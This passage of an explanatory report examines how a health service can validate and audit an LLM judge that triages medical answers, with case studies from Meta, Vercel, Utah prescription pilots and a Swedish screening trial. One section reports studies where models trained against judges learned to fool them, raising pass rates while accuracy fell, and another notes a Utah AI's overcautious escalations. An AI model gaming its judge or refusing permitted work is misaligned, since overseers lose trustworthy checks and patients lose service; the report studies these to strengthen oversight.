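By these standards, the health service shouldn't use its judge to estimate the overall defect rate, even though using the judge to choose which answers experts read saves it a lot of money.

The minimum of 30 labels is also far too low for rare defects. A random 30 of the service's answers would contain no defects about 71% of the time. About one time in five, the judge and the expert would agree on all 30, and the correction would then treat the judge as perfect. When this happens, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one where the judge misses a defect and one where it flags a good answer, and saying so in the results. Labelling more answers would be better for the health service.

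### Choosing which cases to label

Experts can label fewer cases if they spend more of their time where the judge is unreliable. Kim gives an example with two classes of 500 cases each, where R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 expert labels takes at least 94 labels, 33 from the class with the higher R² and 61 from the other. Taking 150 from the first and 45 from the second is just as precise but requires more than twice as many labels.

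The split matters less than that comparison suggests. By Kim's formula, labelling the same share of both classes would take about 101 labels, only 7 more than the best design. The largest saving Kim reports over an equal share is 12.9%, when R² is 0.8 in one class and 0.1 in the other. When the values are 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%. A service that doesn't know R² for each class can use equal shares without losing much.

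What the service wants to measure matters more. Kim's example assumes that the experts' ratings vary equally in both classes, but defects in the health service's top class are more common and far more harmful. Here is the best split of 1,000 labels for two purposes, given the defect rate and R² in each class.

| Kind of answer | To estimate the defect rate | To estimate total harm |
|---|---|---|
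| General information | 866 | 83 |
| Symptoms and medicines | 116 | 223 |
| Dosing, pregnancy and emergencies | 18 | 694 |

A team that wanted only the most precise overall defect rate would use nearly all its labels on general information. That rate is a poor measure for a service whose defects differ so much in harm. Reporting each class separately or estimating the total harm would be more useful. Experts already read everything in the top class, so the new labels would go to the other two.

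The judge can also help choose cases within a class. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each case a higher chance of an expert label if the judge is likely to be wrong about it. For each case, they start with the judge's prediction. If an expert labelled the case, they add the gap between the expert and the judge, divided by the case's chance of selection:

estimate = average over all cases of [judge + (expert − judge) / chance of selection]

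The second part is zero for a case without an expert label. The method combines the weighting from Pinterest with prediction-powered inference, which is the version of the method in which every case has the same chance of getting an expert label. In the best experiment, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than random sampling without a model.

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) cites the best rule for estimating an average, which is to make each answer's chance of getting an expert label proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. The health service can approximate this by grouping answers by the judge's verdict. A flagged general answer has a 13.9% chance of being defective, compared with 0.21% for a passed one, so its true status is much less certain. Flagged general answers should therefore be about 7.5 times as likely to get a label.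 The table shows how this would change the allocation of the 500 extra labels introduced at the start.

| Answers that experts don't otherwise read | Number | Labels with equal chances | Labels with the best chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information, flagged | 5,175 | 26 | 143 |
| General information, passed | 84,825 | 431 | 313 |
| Symptoms and medicines, passed | 8,415 | 43 | 44 |

If every case is equally likely to be chosen for expert labeling, the margin of error for the service's defect rate is about 0.84 percentage points. Using the judge's verdicts to correct the estimate reduces the margin to 0.79, but using them to choose which cases experts label reduces it to 0.55. Reaching 0.55 with equal chances and without the judge would take about 1,170 labels, so using the judge to choose cases saves around $13,400 a month. When defects are rare, the judge is far more useful for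 choosing what experts label than for replacing their labels.

The gain depends on knowing where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that sampling by poor uncertainty scores can make the estimate noisier than sampling every item with equal probability, and recommends a mixture of the two. A judge's stated confidence is often a poor measure of its uncertainty, so it is safer to base the sampling probabilities on its verdict and the item's stakes class.

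The service should also set each item's chance of being selected for review before the experts start. If it changes those chances in response to incoming labels, the usual margins of error may no longer hold. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume a fixed plan, though some newer ones don't.

Cases picked without a known chance of selection don't belong in an estimate of overall quality, because nobody can say how many other answers each one represents. Choosing cases deliberately is still useful for testing a judge. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues measured a judge's agreement with people up to 41% more precisely by choosing which cases to label instead of drawing them at random.

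Even the best design will be unreliable in a single month. The 357 labels on passed answers would contain less than one defect on average, and none in about two months out of five. In those months, the usual formula would give much too narrow an interval, because the estimated defect rate among passed answers would be zero. If the service combines a year of samples, it should find about ten such defects, and the margin around the yearly defect rate will fall to about 0.16 points.

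## Auditing what passed without an expert

An overall defect rate can hold steady while the judge passes answers with the same dangerous error every day. Each month the health service leaves 8,415 passed answers on symptoms and medicines unread and accepts that about 36 of them are defective. But it has no protection against a new error that the judge makes confidently and consistently, because such an error will hardly change the review queue.

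Suppose a popular heartburn medicine gets a new warning, and 100 answers a month leave it out. The judge has no information about the warning either, so it flags only 5 of the 100, for unrelated reasons and at its usual false alarm rate, and passes the other 95. The experts still receive 585 flagged answers, and nobody would notice that 149 of them are now defective instead of 144. But the number of defective answers that pass has risen from 36 to 131 a month, and the harm from $36,000 to $131,000. A confidence threshold wouldn't help, because the judge passes these answers with high confidence.

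### Why a second model can't do the audit

Having another model reread the passed answers would be much cheaper than paying experts, but models tend to share errors, as they do on a panel of judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied the errors of Jev, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities without an explanation. They took its 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-rated texts and looked at how three LLM judges from different companies had graded the same items. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 95% of the time.

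Human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. But repeated errors were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, which a service would never escalate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are accurate or come from the same developer. But switching developers may not reduce shared errors much. When Hossain and colleagues compared frontier judges on one benchmark, the average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier judges and small open ones was only 0.07. A weaker judge could therefore flag extra answers for experts to read, but if it finds no errors, that is poor evidence that the answers are sound.

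### The random audit

The audit itself needs people and a random draw.

1. Each month, the service lists every answer that the judge passed and nobody read, separately for each stakes class.
2. Someone who isn't responsible for the judge draws a random sample and saves the list. Nobody may swap a difficult answer for an easier one.
3. The software mixes the sample into the ordinary queue, so the experts don't know which answers the judge passed.
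4. For each defect, the expert records the cause and how much harm it could do.
5. Staff search the rest of the month's answers for the same error. After one missing heartburn warning, a search for the medicine's name should find most of the others.

Every answer also needs a record of which judge passed it. At Lowe's, Kumar M and colleagues store the judge model, prompt version, configuration and date with each graded record. Without these details, auditors couldn't tell whether a defect got past the current judge or an earlier one.

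A sample of 300 costs $6,000 and has a 97% chance of including at least one of the 95 answers without the heartburn warning. If an error affects only 20 answers a month, the chance of catching it is 51% in one month and 88% over three. The 500 random labels that the service already buys to estimate overall quality include only 44 answers from this group, so it would need another 256 to reach 300.

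### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the experts find no defects in the sample. The bound used earlier for cases without an error, 1 − δ^(1/n), gives the highest plausible defect rate, *p*. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A clean sample of 300 answers, meaning one with no defects, shows only that the defect rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.5%, the service would need a clean sample of about 600, which would cost $12,000 to review. The true rate is 0.43%, so the judge meets that target, but a sample of 600 would contain two or three defects on average and would be clean only about 8% of the time.

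Allowing a few defects means taking a larger sample.

| Defects found | Highest plausible rate | Answers needed to show under 0.5% | Answers needed to show under 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 600 | 135 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 950 | 215 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 1,260 | 285 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 1,550 | 350 |

Even so, 0.43% is so close to 0.5% that the service would need roughly 56,000 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would use almost seven months of passed answers and cost more than $1.1 million.

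Testing against the break-even rate of 2.2% makes more sense. A sample of 300 with no more than two defects would show that the defect rate is below that, and at the true rate the service would get such a sample about 86% of the time.

Because experts miss about one defect in ten, each limit should be about a ninth higher.

### Rare defects that can kill

Suppose one passed answer a month tells somebody with a heart attack to rest at home. A monthly sample of 300 has a 3.6% chance of including it. Over a year of audits, the service would have a 65% chance of missing all twelve such answers.

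More sampling doesn't solve this. To show that such defects occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passed answers, the service would need to check 30,000 of them and find no such defects, which would cost $600,000. Even then, a rate just under that limit would mean about ten dangerous answers a year.

For defects like this, the service needs full review or a safeguard that works even when the judge misses the problem. One is the rule that puts questions about pressure in the chest in the top class. Staff can test it without waiting for real cases, by trying it on 300 such questions, each worded differently. If the rule catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar questions, by the rule of three. Some of the questions should come from past conversations, because real users may describe their symptoms in ways that staff didn't think of.

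### A new version of the judge

A random audit measures how the judge performed last month. Several changes can make that result out of date, most obviously a new version of the judge.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models as essay graders. All five version changes in the study made the grading stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One judge's provider also cut off access to it partway through the study.

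Newer versions of a model aren't always stricter or better judges. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the old version's top 30% dropped out of the new version's top 30%. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed a problem. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the scores, and the new Mistral Small could still tell good code from bad. A service therefore has to test a new version on its own cases with its own prompt.

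Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on labelled cases before the new version decides anything. If the new version no longer separates good work from bad, the health service shouldn't use it. If the two versions rank the cases more differently than two runs of the same version do, the service should regrade old work or keep the old judge. If the new version is only stricter or more lenient overall, recalibrating is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the exact cut-offs after seeing some of the data, so these are only a starting point. One cut-off, that no more than half the cases should get the same score, makes no sense for a judge that passes most answers. The service should compare the two versions' catch rates and false alarm rates instead.

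Regrading the service's full calibration set of 300 cases costs $6, or about $180 a month if done daily. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading the same 20 essays detected four of the five version changes, though detecting the smallest change took about 100. Pass-or-flag verdicts carry less information than scores, so the service should use all 300 cases.

Regrading the calibration set also helps explain a sudden change in the flag rate. If flags on symptom answers jump from 585 to 800, either the answers have got worse or the judge has become stricter. The answers in the calibration set never change, so if the judge's verdicts on them shift, the judge must have changed.

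Li (2026) warns in *Who Drifted* against repeating an ordinary significance test every time a new result arrives, which raised a false alarm in 75% of simulations where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a betting account. It starts with $1 and stakes part of the balance on each regraded case, betting that the judge has become stricter. An alarm is raised if the balance reaches $40. If the judge hasn't changed, the balance doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. A second account bets that the judge has become more lenient, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the service checks. The method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 test runs.

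### New models and new questions

The calibration set contains the old model's answers to old questions, so the judge can still grade it as well as before while grading new material badly.

Singh, Xu and colleagues trained small models as judges to pick the correct one of two answers, using training answers from older, weaker models (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ICLR 2026). On mathematics questions, all nine judges scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers improved all nine, by up to 7.6 points, and only slightly reduced their accuracy on the old ones. The judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions that weren't in the training data.

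These losses may differ in size for a large general model that works from a prompt. But the health service's team also tuned its judge's prompt on particular cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 80% of a small tuning set but only 51.9% of the full set.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, show that a tuned prompt can do worse than the original when the inputs change. They kept the judge model the same, retuned its prompt as it graded a stream of 500 shop chatbot messages, and abruptly changed the mix of good and bad messages partway through. Before the change, the tuned prompt in one test had 58% less error than the original prompt. Just after the change it had 12% more, and after two more rounds of tuning it had 25% less. Most of the tuning methods likewise recovered only part of their earlier advantage.

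Retuning when recent errors rose did at least as well as a fixed schedule in seven of eight settings. However, every message in the study received a human score immediately. In the health service's middle class, experts see only the flagged answers and the audit sample, so a rise in missed defects would take much longer to detect.

The service should run a retest before it releases a new model, using a fresh calibration set of that model's answers, which costs $12,000. New kinds of questions are harder to spot because nobody announces them. The service can check its logs for topics, languages and medicines that the calibration set doesn't cover, and label a sample of the answers that involve them.

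### Answers written to please the judge

A judge can also become less reliable because the service keeps using it to improve the answers. Any change that raises the pass rate looks like progress, even if it only makes errors harder for the judge to detect.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them whenever a judge accepted their answers. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers, but even a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted about half of them by the end of training.

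In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found the same pattern when a model trained on its own verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% of the answers were correct. A panel of three model families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

The models in both studies were small, and Zhou suppressed their reasoning to keep accuracy low. Zhou also shows that a pass rate can exceed the true share of correct answers by at most the share of wrong answers. For symptom answers, that is only 2 points, but a gap that large would mean that all 180 defective answers passed, doing $180,000 of harm a month.

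A service can run into this problem without training a model. Zhou saw it when a judge picked the best of several answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic prompt optimiser found keywords that raised the judge's scores and put them in a standard opening to every explanation. A health service that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest pass rate takes the same kind of risk.

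If the pass rate rises while the defect rate in the random audit stays the same, the system may be fooling the judge. To test for this, the service needs expert labels that nobody has used to choose a prompt or a model. The service can also make the judge harder to fool. In Zhou's tests, a judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% for a judge with only an instruction to recompute. A judge of dosing answers could calculate the dose from a product table before considering the one in the answer.

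| Change | First sign | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Different verdicts on the calibration set | Catch rate and false alarm rate, before the new version decides anything |
| New model writing the answers | The release itself | Fresh expert labels on the new model's answers |
| New kinds of question | Unfamiliar topics, languages or medicines in the logs | A labelled sample of the new kind |
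| Answers tuned to the judge | Pass rate rises but audited defects don't fall | Expert labels that nobody used for tuning |

### Rules for changing the amount of review

The service should write rules for when audit results justify less review and when they require more. It should do this before it has any results, because someone will propose less review once the results are good.

For example, experts read all 200 answers a month about morning sickness because they concern pregnancy. The product team would like them to stop reading the ones that the judge passes. If the service's doctors estimate that a defect in these answers does $2,000 of harm on average, reading a passed answer is worth the money when its chance of being defective is above 1.1%. By the rule of three, the service therefore needs about 270 passed answers with no defects before experts stop reading them. The judge passes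 about 182 a month, so this takes six or seven weeks. The evidence costs nothing extra because the experts are already reading the answers. If the judge performs no better here than in the rest of the top class, the test will correctly fail about 95% of the time.

The service should fix the number of cases in advance, because a team that checks every week and stops at the first good result will sometimes succeed by luck. All the cases should come from this use, with the current judge and the current model, and the count should start again if either changes. Review should then fall in steps, as in Utah's prescription pilot, for example from every passed answer to half and then to one in ten. The product team can present the evidence, but a senior clinician with no launch targets should make the decision.

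The software should restore expert review automatically when the judge or the model changes, or when results on the calibration set trigger an alarm. Any reviewer who finds a serious defect in a passed answer should also be able to restore review without a meeting. Only the senior clinician should be able to reduce review again, and only after the service has collected new evidence.

Minor defects need a different trigger, because 300 passed symptom answers will include at least one in most months. The service could act when it finds four or more in a month. At the current defect rate, this would cause a false alarm in about one month in 25. If the rate rose to 2.2%, the service would find four or more in about 90% of months.

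The service should be slower to reduce review than to restore it, because stopping too early can cost much more than continuing too long. Reading the passed morning sickness answers for a month longer than necessary costs $3,640. If the service stops reading them and a new judge version then misses every defect, the extra harm is about $18,000 a month. That mistake would also take longer to discover. With experts reading one passed answer in ten, the service would need about 15 months to collect another 270 labels, compared with six or seven weeks under full review.

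Factory inspectors have used the same asymmetry for decades. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-105, a supplier normally needed ten accepted lots in a row to qualify for reduced inspection, and lost that status after one rejected lot.

The service also needs enough expert time to follow its own rule. Restoring full review of morning sickness answers would take about 30 hours of expert time a month, which the service could probably find. Reading all 8,415 passed symptom answers would take about 1,400 hours. For symptom answers, the rule should therefore limit the extra review to the affected topic and send users who ask about that topic to an expert-approved page until experts have fixed the cause.

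## Results from code review, prescription renewals and breast screening

Meta, the state of Utah and a breast screening programme in Sweden have published results from tiered review in real use. At Meta, an LLM judge reads changes to the company's code. In Utah, a company's generative AI interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. The Swedish programme uses an AI that reads X-ray images and involves no language model. Only the Swedish researchers assigned cases to the new workflow at random, so their results are the easiest to interpret.

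### Code review at Meta

At most software companies, a colleague reads each change to the code before it goes live. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with AI agents writing much of the code, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code in each change from a person doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. As with its product risk reviews, Meta responded by automating the easier cases. Its system, RADAR, can approve and merge a change without a human reviewer.

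What a change has to pass depends on where it came from.

| Source of the change | Entry requirement | Usual risk limit | LLM reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that makes the same edit every time | Someone has approved the script | None | No |
| Script that uses an LLM | Someone has approved its set-up | Lowest-risk 20% | Yes |
| AI coding agent with stored instructions | Clean 60-day record | Lowest-risk 20%, or 50% with a strong record | Yes |
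| Person | Suitable role and an on-call team | Lowest-risk 5% | Yes |

The risk limits apply to scores from a machine learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident (a failure in the live service). With a limit of 20%, only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores can continue. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one has set its limit for automated changes so loosely that it has practically no effect.

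Meta keeps a separate record for each set of instructions the coding agent works from, such as those for removing unused code. Over the previous 60 days, the resulting changes must have caused no production incidents, people must have rejected or reverted (undone) few of them, and enough must have gone live for the record to be informative. The agent can put through up to 2,000 changes a day using a set with a strong record.

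This is a sensible way to justify lighter review, because the evidence applies to only one use and a single incident cancels it. But Adams and colleagues don't say how many changes are enough. By the rule of three, 300 changes without an incident show only that fewer than 1% cause one, and the actual rate for ordinary code changes is probably far lower.

Some changes go to a person whatever their score, including changes to open-source code, to code covered by US financial reporting law and to anything that already needs an extra review. Meta also keeps a list of instructions that have caused incidents or that affect sensitive areas, and RADAR can never merge changes made with those instructions.

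The LLM reviewer reads the code itself. It sorts edits into safe categories, such as extra logging or better documentation, and looks for signs of risk, such as a suspected bug or security hole. It can approve a change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10. The confidence requirement may add little, because models usually state high confidence anyway, so the ban on signs of risk is probably the stricter test.

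Fixed checks, such as automated tests, come last. Approved changes from automated sources then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. A change written by a person may go live before a human reviews it, or without any human review if it meets stricter criteria.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and has handled up to 25,000 in a day. RADAR changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

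### Why a fiftieth doesn't mean safer

These figures can't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR handles only changes that were already unlikely to cause problems. In the paper's example of what the risk score aims for, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% include only 40%, so a change in that group is about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than one in the riskiest 10%, even before review. RADAR's limits are much stricter than this and it also excludes sensitive code, so selection alone could plausibly explain the whole difference.

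The health service could produce an equally flattering figure. If it sent out all its general answers unchecked and had experts read everything else, the average harm would be $0.50 per unchecked answer and $11.80 per answer read by an expert, so sending answers out unread would look 24 times as safe as having a pharmacist check them.

It is also unclear which changes the two rates cover. Adams and colleagues calculate both as a share of the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from merged changes, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high.

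A footnote says experts examined all the incidents, and seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That would be more useful evidence than the comparison of rates, since it concerns what human review would have added. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how the experts decided.

Meta could run a fair test by sending a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers. One in fifty would be about 300 a day at the peak rate. If the reviewers found almost nothing wrong, and the changes they had reviewed caused as many problems later as the rest, Meta would have good evidence that human review added little.

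The evidence for loosening the risk limit has a similar weakness. During the rollout, Meta moved one limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so that the safer half of changes could qualify instead of only the safest quarter. The paper concludes that this let RADAR approve more changes without reducing safety. However, it gives the approval rate only after the move (60.31%), and its revert and incident figures combine all 535,000 changes.

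The most relevant changes here are those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which could qualify only under the new limit. Even if they caused incidents several times as often as the safest quarter, the total might barely rise, because it includes all the earlier changes. Meta should therefore report this group separately. The paper acknowledges that other parts of the system may also have changed at about the same time.

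RADAR seems to save time. The median time in review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed, although easier changes would probably have gone through faster anyway. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from submitting a change to closing it, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that changes with human review took several times as long.

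Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that Meta didn't assign changes at random, that an incident is hard to trace to one change when several go live together, and that developers may fix a fault without recording an incident. They add that review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and that this could decline as automation expands.

Meta's results may not carry over to other organisations, even other software companies. Meta tests its code automatically and releases changes gradually, so it can still catch errors after review. It can also usually undo a bad change, whereas the health service can't take back an answer that a parent has already acted on.

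### Vercel's two classes

In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web hosting company Vercel describes its own simpler system. An LLM labels each change to its largest codebase as high or low risk, for about 5 cents per change. A human must review high-risk changes and any change that affects 100 or more files or a protected part of the code. All other changes can merge without human review.

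Vercel introduced the system in stages. It first had the LLM label changes without affecting them, then showed the labels to developers, who could dispute them, and only then let the LLM approve changes. The company decided beforehand to end the experiment if, for example, the revert rate was more than three times the usual 1.7%.

Developers merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none. They reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that somebody had reviewed anyway. This is a better comparison than Meta's, because the LLM had labelled both groups low-risk. But developers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have chosen the ones they were less sure about. Chance alone would also produce a difference like this about one time in five. Still, with no reverts among 671 changes, the true revert rate for similar unreviewed changes is probably below 0.6%.

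Human review was an undemanding standard here. Before the experiment, more than half of approvals came without a comment, and 18% took less than five minutes. The only rollback linked to an incident came from a change that the LLM had labelled high-risk and a person had then approved. Once reviewers had fewer changes to read, the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This is consistent with reviewers paying more attention to high-risk changes, although other things may have changed too.

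Vercel's LLM labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk. That is reasonable when the likely mistake is a badly coloured button, but the health service should do the opposite and treat a case as high-risk unless there is evidence that the risk is low.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time to see whether an AI product is safe. Under such an agreement, the company Doctronic has used generative AI since January 2026 to handle prescription renewals for about 190 medicines, mostly for chronic conditions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

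The patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the medicine's label. Doctronic compares the label with the latest prescription on record. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in health, and applies clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time. The agreement also provides for an LLM judge to review every conversation, but the results published so far come from physicians.

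Under the agreement, physicians were to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal soon after it went out. After that, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes looser checks, with a 10% sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third. The difference matters because the agreement has a physician see every case in the second phase.

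In May, the state published results from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 66 of the 72. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information about the others, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought renewing was appropriate.

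The 97% figure is generous because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the total but never lower it. If another physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved and had questioned 9% of them, both would have approved only about 83% of the recommendations. Checking only the questioned renewals would also miss errors that the AI and the first physician shared.

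The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI didn't ask about a new symptom, the record would look complete and the physician would have little reason to object. To find such gaps, a physician would have to interview some patients again without seeing the AI's notes.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they had already seen the recommendation they were approving or questioning, both of which make high agreement easier to reach. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is the right comparison, but it has the same problem if the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation first. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the health law scholar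 Michelle Mello had criticized the lack of a planned independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overcautious, or about 9 of every 100 requests. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. If the company does this, the count towards lighter review should start again.

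### The licensing board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said the board had learned of the pilot only after it started. They also argued that each renewal needs a new clinical judgment, because a patient who keeps refilling a prescription without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

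The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They promised to share data with the board, and the two sides have since set up a working group.

The state's reply answers the concern about patients in the first phase well, but it is less convincing about later phases, when a prescription can reach the pharmacy before any physician has seen it. The case for moving to those phases depends on results from the first, and agreement among the company's own physicians is weak evidence for it.

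The state has since made it harder to move to the second phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Doctronic originally qualified after 250 cases in total. Each group of medicines now needs 250 cases of its own, and the state still has to approve the move. The original total averaged little more than one case per medicine, on a list that includes blood thinners such as apixaban. If a group's 250 renewals contained no serious errors, that would show that such errors occur in fewer than 1.2% of cases in that group.

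After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its original term ran to October 2026, and the state says any continuation is a separate decision.

### Stricter tests in newer pilots

The Doctronic agreement lists agreement with physicians as a measure but sets no minimum. Later pilots have one. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, another renewal company, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would be too low if Legion's physicians also count a request for more information as a disagreement.

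Legion could still pass and move on with four disagreements in 250, a result consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.7%.

Nolla Health's AI, which Utah approved in October, writes new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that review decreases in three stages.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
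| What the AI does | Renews about 190 medicines | Renews existing prescriptions | Starts acne treatment |
| Physician approves each case first | 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

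Nolla's review loosens sooner even though a new prescription is usually riskier than a renewal. This makes sense given the stakes, because the AI can prescribe only a few treatments that go on the skin and must turn away or escalate children, pregnant patients and severe cases. A hundred patients without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is below 3%. That evidence would be far too weak for blood thinners but may be acceptable for acne creams.

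The state's general rules for pilots like Nolla's are stricter in some ways. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Before moving to the next stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement and no case in which the AI broke a rule that should have stopped it. A severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and restores full physician review.

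None of the pilots compares its patients with people who renewed or started treatment in the usual way. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. The state could offer the service to a random half of the people who ask for it, then compare how many in each half miss doses or end up in hospital. A small pilot could measure missed doses, but measuring serious harm would require many more patients because it is rare.

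### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI support. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a scan by itself. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

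The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the woman's next screening. They include cancers the radiologists missed and some that grew quickly afterwards. They are found because the woman develops symptoms or has another test, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the radiologists to find their own mistakes.

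| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (catch rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show whether AI support lowers the rate.

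The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the group with AI, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help some women, while others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Two years of follow-up can't show how many women are in each group.

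The researchers assigned women to each method at random, so the groups should have been alike in every other way, including their risk of cancer. The comparisons at Meta and Vercel lack this random assignment. If the researchers had given AI-supported reading only to women with low risk scores, it would have seemed to prevent many cancers.

Although the trial was randomised, it can't show which part of the new workflow helped, because the AI both chose which scans got a second reader and showed the radiologists where to look. It therefore can't settle whether the first reader should work without seeing the AI's findings, as the health service's experts do. The trial also tested one image-reading system in one country, and its catch rate can't be used to predict how well an LLM judge would do on medical answers.

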